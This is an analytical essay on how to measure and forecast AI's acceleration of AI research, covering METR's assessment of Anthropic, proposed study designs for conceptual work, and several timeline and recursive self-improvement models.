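There appears to be no public assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind comparable to METR's study of Anthropic. METR has worked with both companies, and with Meta and Amazon, on trial risk assessments, and they have given it access to models. However, a risk assessment doesn't have to estimate how fast a company is progressing. METR's 1.4-fold figure includes models from all developers, but it can't show how much AI is speeding up any one of them.

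Alphabet has said that AI generates half of Google's new code, which is hard to compare with Anthropic's figure. AI's share of the code doesn't show how much total output has changed. If programmers wrote 100 lines a day before AI and still do, a half share for AI means that output has doubled to 200. If they now write only 50, output hasn't changed. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects more generally that "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what a company works on. The commenter also suggests that outsiders could write the survey they would like companies to give their researchers, since the companies may not know what to ask. If several companies used the same survey, differences between their answers would not come from the wording.

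### What a study of conceptual work would need

To find out whether AI is speeding up conceptual work, a company would first have to record where ideas come from. Researchers could log each proposal before anyone tests it, along with who or what suggested it and how others changed it. The log should include rejected proposals too. Suppose a team used to test 10 ideas a month and 2 worked, and with AI it tests 40 and 4 work. Its successes have doubled, but the share of ideas that work has fallen from 20% to 10%. Without the log, the company couldn't tell whether the team was having better ideas or just testing more of them.

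It will often be unclear whether an idea came from the researcher or the AI. A model may list 20 directions, for example, and a researcher may combine two of them into a new one. The log could record this as joint work and keep the earlier versions, so that someone else can later judge which step mattered most. Researchers would need some assurance that managers wouldn't use the log to assess them, or they would have a reason to claim the AI's ideas as their own.

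Next, experienced researchers should rate the proposals without knowing their origin. As in a student trial, an editor could put them all into the same short format. Ratings measure only what the raters like, so the company should compare them with how the proposals turn out. It should also pursue a random sample of the proposals the raters would reject, perhaps one in ten, to learn whether the raters are turning down good ideas. TasteVal can score experimental choices within days, but the company might have to wait a year to see whether colleagues use a definition or a safety argument and whether anyone finds a serious flaw in it.

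A before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of a new model with everything else that changed that month. The company could instead give each new model to a random half of its teams at first and to the rest four weeks later. Suppose there are 20 teams, and a typical difference between two teams' output is a factor of about 1.5, or 0.4 on a logarithmic scale (both numbers are invented). The smallest effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is then

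e^(2.8 × 0.4 × √(2/10)) ≈ 1.65-fold.

A single new model is likely to add less than that. If the company redrew the teams for each of four releases and combined the results, the study could detect a 1.28-fold effect, provided the releases had similar effects. It would still measure only each model's advantage over the previous one, and that advantage would look smaller if teams shared ideas.

Delaying a new model for half of Anthropic's teams would slow the company only modestly, though it might object to any delay because its competitors don't wait. If the model makes teams 1.2 times as fast, a four-week delay for half of them loses about 8% of four weeks' output, or less than two working days. Four weeks is too short to complete much conceptual research, so the study should compare the proposals that teams write during the delay and follow up on them afterwards.

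The company would also have to count compute, including what the models use for reasoning. Suppose teams with a new model get twice as much done but use 1.8 times as much compute. Greenblatt's formula implies that the extra compute alone would speed them up by a factor of 1.8^0.45, or about 1.3, so the model would account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. His exponents are probably wrong for philosophy, which needs few experiments, but a model that tries thousands of arguments can still use a lot of compute.

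The study should cover unreleased models, because staff may be using them for the most important work. Outside evaluators should be able to test these models with their own questions. METR's records and interviews were enough to study benchmark trends, but a company that doesn't test conceptual work has no records of it to share.

Finally, the company and the evaluators should agree beforehand on which results they will publish, however the study turns out. If the company could decide after seeing the results, it might publish only the ones that suited it. It could publish the number of proposals, the average ratings for each source and the estimated effect of a new model while revealing little about how it trains its models, and it could keep the proposals secret.

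### Confidentiality and outside checking

METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that the redacted evidence included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and had the right to disclose whether a redaction mattered. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

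Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive even for people who care only about safety, because a report meant to warn about acceleration would do harm if competitors learned from it how to accelerate.

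Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing a lot in August that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. If disclosure brings mostly criticism, other companies may reveal less. But voluntary access lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason not to offend the company. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena wouldn't depend on the company's permission, but it might make companies more careful about what they write down.

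McCandlish's argument applies best to training methods and much less to aggregate results. A competitor would learn little from knowing that a staggered release had made teams 1.2 times as productive. The argument also doesn't rule out letting a few more outsiders see the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Another group might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same data. Anthropic could let a second team read the evidence under the same terms, before that team knew what METR had concluded, and publish both estimates.

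Publishing the details after a delay would protect trade secrets too, since most of them lose their value as the field advances. Researchers could then check METR's reasoning and improve the methods for the next assessment. Delayed publication would be less useful to governments. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, a one-year delay would hide about as much progress as it used to make in two years from anyone deciding how to respond.

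## How the measurements enter forecasts of research acceleration

Most forecasts of research acceleration follow the same steps. The forecaster starts with a test score, estimates what share of research tasks an AI with that score could take over, and converts that share into an uplift in the speed of research. Faster research produces better models sooner, and those models take over more tasks, which speeds up research further.

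Suppose AI takes over half of a company's research work and does it almost instantly. Staff finish the rest in half the time the whole used to take, so the uplift is 2. Greenblatt's formula raises the uplift to the power 0.55, so with the same compute, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. At 90%, the uplift is 10 and progress is 3.5 times as fast. At 95%, the uplift is 20 and progress is 5.2 times as fast. The last few per cent of tasks therefore have a large effect on the speed of progress, and they probably include much of the conceptual work that tests measure least well.

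Estimating the pace of research from a benchmark score involves a lot of guesswork. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR enlarged its task suite in January, suggested that AI companies would do research about twice as fast once models had a time horizon of six months. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that benchmark progress had become 1.9 times as fast, implies that AI had made the company about 1.7 times as fast by October. Leading public models had horizons of about a working week at that time. Most of the predicted speed-up had therefore arrived with a horizon roughly 25 times shorter than the essay expected, although Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons.

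### When half the work becomes ten times faster

Suppose a project needs 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of conceptual work. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes 5 hours and the project takes 55 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If the conceptual work also becomes twice as fast, it takes 25 hours and the project takes 30, a speed-up of about 3.3 times.

More generally, suppose coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, while conceptual work becomes c times as fast. Then

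overall speed-up = 1 / (p / s + (1 − p) / c).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. After the tenfold gain, coding takes 5 of the project's 55 hours. Another tenfold gain in coding would raise the overall speed-up from 1.8 to just under 2, while making conceptual work 20% faster would raise it to 2.1. Because nobody has a good measurement of c, a forecaster who knows the coding speed-up exactly can still be wrong about the overall speed-up by a factor of nearly two.

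The formula assumes that every project needs coding and conceptual work in fixed proportions. Researchers may instead switch to projects that need more coding. If they keep dividing their time equally, and the value of their work follows METR's square-root formula, output rises by a factor of √(s × c).

| Coding | Conceptual work | Speed-up with fixed proportions | Speed-up if more code can replace other work |
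|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | Unchanged | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 times as fast | Twice as fast | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 times as fast | Unchanged | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100 times as fast | Twice as fast | 3.9 | 14 |

The choice between these assumptions matters more as coding gets faster. The square-root formula seems to overstate research acceleration when coding becomes extremely fast, since a hundred times as much code is unlikely to make up for a lack of ideas.

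Researchers can also replace some of their thinking with experiments. Suppose testing an idea used to take five hours of thinking and five of coding, and one idea in five worked, so each success took 50 hours. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, each success takes 27.5 hours. If the researcher then thinks for only one hour per idea and only one in ten works, each test takes 1.5 hours and each success takes 15, which is 3.3 times as fast as before AI. Under the original approach, reaching 15 hours would require AI to double the speed of conceptual work as well, but here it hasn't helped with any of the thinking.

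But the researcher now runs an experiment every 1.5 hours instead of every ten, which takes nearly seven times as much compute. It is unclear whether companies can keep using more compute in place of thought. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how well research labour and compute could replace each other at four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but that analysis is among the redacted evidence. In philosophy, experiments rarely settle anything, so running more of them can't replace thought.

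### From automated coding to research taste

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The project is a forecasting group known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. One of the model's milestones is an automated coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

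Progress between milestones depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. In the original version, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute at which an automated coder would arrive. They had to guess what horizon an automated coder would need and whether each doubling of the horizon would come more easily than the last.

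Both guesses affect the forecast date. If the horizon is now 40 hours and an automated coder needs one of about five working years, the horizon must double eight more times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 29 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to under 21 months. In the actual model, Kwa found that the assumption about later doublings could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

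In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. But time horizons were becoming harder to use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and one, which it preferred, based on coding uplift.

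A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo put current coding uplift at 2, judged that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.5, the date would slip by five months. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, it would slip by 21. The doubling time therefore needs the best evidence, but it rests partly on Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly out of deference to other researchers.

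The project found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the uncertain parameters for all three methods.

Once the automated coder arrives, research taste and compute determine the pace of research. Compute limits how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. The model's taste parameters come mainly from judgement. In August, Eli Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's. His reason was a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research, which used tasks with verifiable results.

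The latest version, from November 10, changed much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them most. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

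| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending uplift per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Running the full model and keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

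The full model gives the earliest date partly because the simulations that pass the filter usually have high research taste. In the median one, AI's taste already matched a median researcher's in September. This is an inference from the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, which could have had other causes. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that extra compute for experiments probably caused some of it. If so, the filter wrongly attributes some of compute's effect to AI's taste.

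The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, the pace without AI would have been 1.06 or 1.4 times the old one. AI's contribution would then be a factor of about 1.2 (1.3 / 1.06) at the low end and about 2.1 (3 / 1.4) at the high end. Filtering for 1.2 would presumably give a much later date. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors.

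### A model with eight parameters

Kwa wanted a forecast that was easier to understand and less sensitive to time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his version, which has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model had 33. Its main equation gives the rate at which software efficiency S improves:

rate = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

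L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so L is divided by (1 − f), as in the bottleneck formula when AI's share of the work takes no time. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and a higher β makes further improvements harder to find.

The share f rises with effective compute along the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits to task success. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He also assumed that going from 50% to 73% would take about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. This range is wide because nobody has measured how improvements in models translate into automated research.

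The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the exercise and called the parameter values educated guesses. Still, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. If improvements get harder much faster than he expects (β = 0.9), the date for 99% automation moves only to 2034. If automation also spreads slowly, that date moves past 2036.

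Most of the growth in output comes from compute, which is why the model can predict enormous growth without superhuman research taste. At 99% automation, the effective supply of labour is a hundred times larger, but with α at about 0.21, near the middle of Kwa's ranges, this multiplies research output by only 100^0.21, or about 2.6.

He made his forecast on February 10, nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In July, he guessed that uplift at Anthropic was about 2.5, which corresponds to an f of 60%. The 60% figure fits his assumptions if AI was already doing close to half of the company's research tasks in January, but suggests faster automation than he assumed if the share was closer to a quarter.

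### When progress would sustain itself

Neither forecast directly answers whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growing numbers of researchers and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for this. Parker Whitfill is one of the other authors, and the latest version is from September 15. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements:

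return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with Epoch's index. They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They also estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by about 1 / 6.5, or 15%.

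To see where AI stands, they used an Anthropic survey in which engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading Claude model in early 2025, when uplift may have been close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. This is below the threshold even though the engineers probably overestimated their uplift.

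Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% per point, the product in the condition is about 0.56. If people and compute keep growing steadily, progress eventually becomes 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as without the feedback. The pace at Anthropic could therefore double while the feedback is still below the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, and adds that self-amplifying progress can begin before any acceleration is visible.

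The conclusion that AI is still below the threshold is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With everything else unchanged, that would raise the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of the current gain. But research effort may now be growing faster than in the older data they used, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

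The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on this feedback.

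AI might also speed up research only temporarily. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one part to almost nothing and can't improve the other, the run becomes at most twice as efficient. METR's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a similar limit. In its comparison, a better model can reach higher branches, so the limit doesn't by itself show that progress will stall.

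### If conceptual ability differs from coding ability

None of the three models uses a direct measurement of conceptual work.

| Latest version | From coding or benchmark data | From judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, November 10, 2026 | Time horizons, reported coding uplift, METR's estimate for Anthropic | What counts as full automation of coding, how fast research taste improves |
| Kwa's model, February 10, 2026 | Rough estimates of uplift and software progress | How much research AI automates now, how quickly that share will rise |
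| Cunningham and colleagues, September 15, 2026 | Engineers' reported uplift, scores on Epoch's index | Whether the reported uplift applies to research as a whole |

In the AI Futures Model, weak conceptual ability would delay the automated coder only slightly, but it could completely change what follows. Suppose the value of AI's research taste grows in proportion to S^m as software efficiency S rises, while improvements get harder in proportion to S^β. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

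S^(m − β).

If β is 0.5 and m is 0.6, growth speeds up by about 7% each time efficiency doubles, even with no extra people or compute. If m is 0.4, growth slows by about 7% instead. Coding tests can't distinguish these cases, and tests of taste on scored tasks may overestimate m for research that has no score. With Lifland's original settings, m exceeded β in 38% of simulations.

Time horizons could also overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam's comparison put METR-style horizons at 33 times the length of task that OpenAI reports from its own work. If the whole gap were real, and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would delay a forecast by

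log₂ 33 × 3.6 ≈ 18 months.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which would mean the delay keeps growing. The true delay may be shorter, because METR and OpenAI probably time different kinds of workers.

Kwa's model groups planning and early research taste with coding in a single set of tasks. Suppose that a tenth of research is conceptual work that AI can't do. The automated share f would then stop at 90%, so 99% automation would never arrive. AI would multiply labour by 10 instead of 100, which would raise output 1.6-fold instead of 2.6-fold, leaving it about 40% lower. The predicted date of 99% automation is therefore far more sensitive to conceptual ability than the predicted growth is.

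Cunningham and colleagues treat the fourfold uplift as if it applied to all research. If it applies only to coding, and coding is half the work, the overall uplift is 1.6.

| Uplift in coding | Uplift in conceptual work | Overall | Gain per index point | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 9% | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 6% | 1.7 times |
| 4 | None | 1.6 | 3% | 1.2 times |

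At the lower threshold of 7%, whether AI progress is already sustaining itself would depend on which of the first two rows is right. If AI helped more with conceptual work than with coding, the gain would be above 9%. That seems unlikely today, but it could happen once coding is almost instant and companies train mainly for judgement.

### What progress in mathematics implies

Progress in mathematics could help forecasters estimate how much AI speeds up conceptual work, because mathematics is the most impressive intellectual work AI has done outside software. On one view, a model that settles century-old problems has a general research ability that will soon help it choose experiments and build theories. A forecaster who agrees would raise c in the bottleneck formula. On the other view, which Hilton's argument about training signals supports, AI is strong in mathematics because proofs are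 easy to check, so c should stay close to 1 for now.

The Attack Surface, a newsletter that draws on interviews with AI researchers, similarly argues that there is no answer key for which hypotheses will prove promising, and that even veteran researchers can't reliably pick the ideas that will transform a field. This seriously complicates training but doesn't rule out success. People also develop research taste without an answer key, and a superhuman AI researcher would only have to choose better than they do.

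Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term acceleration is more likely to be limited to easily checked work. They expected that this could bring solutions to long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow. The Riemann proof, which came two months later, fits their prediction, but people who think AI's research ability is general would also have expected such proofs. To tell which view is right, forecasters need observations that the two groups would predict differently.

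| Observation | If the ability is general | If cheap checking explains it |
|---|---|---|
| New models on tasks without a score | They improve about as fast as on tasks with one | They fall further behind |
| A reliable checker for a task that lacked one | It helps a little | It helps a great deal |
| New mathematics by AI | Mathematicians soon adopt some of its definitions | Proofs multiply, but useful definitions remain rare |
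| Philosophical arguments | Models catch up without special training | Models improve slowly, or only where companies pay experts to grade |

Some of the evidence favours general ability. Opus 5.0 was nine times as efficient as the older Opus 4.5 in the small variant of TasteVal that hid the scores, and eight times as efficient when the scores were visible. The improvement was therefore about the same in both conditions, although four tasks are too few to be conclusive.

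Other evidence favours the view that AI improves fastest on work that is easy to check. In the political science test, the newest models designed better studies but mostly didn't choose better questions, and METR found that models able to do days of software work still scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Someone who thinks progress comes from general ability could reply that conceptual work is only a few model generations behind. Testing every new model on the same hidden set of arguments would measure that delay. If it stayed at about a year, forecasters could shift the coding trend a year later and use it for conceptual work. If it kept growing, they would need a separate trend.

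A similar dispute concerns what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli points out that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it can't show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that surpasses experts at everything else. People who expect a long delay often argue that the AI would need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. But Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system could discover algorithms that learn from much less data. That would shorten the delay even if AI's current strength in mathematics comes entirely from answers being easy to check.
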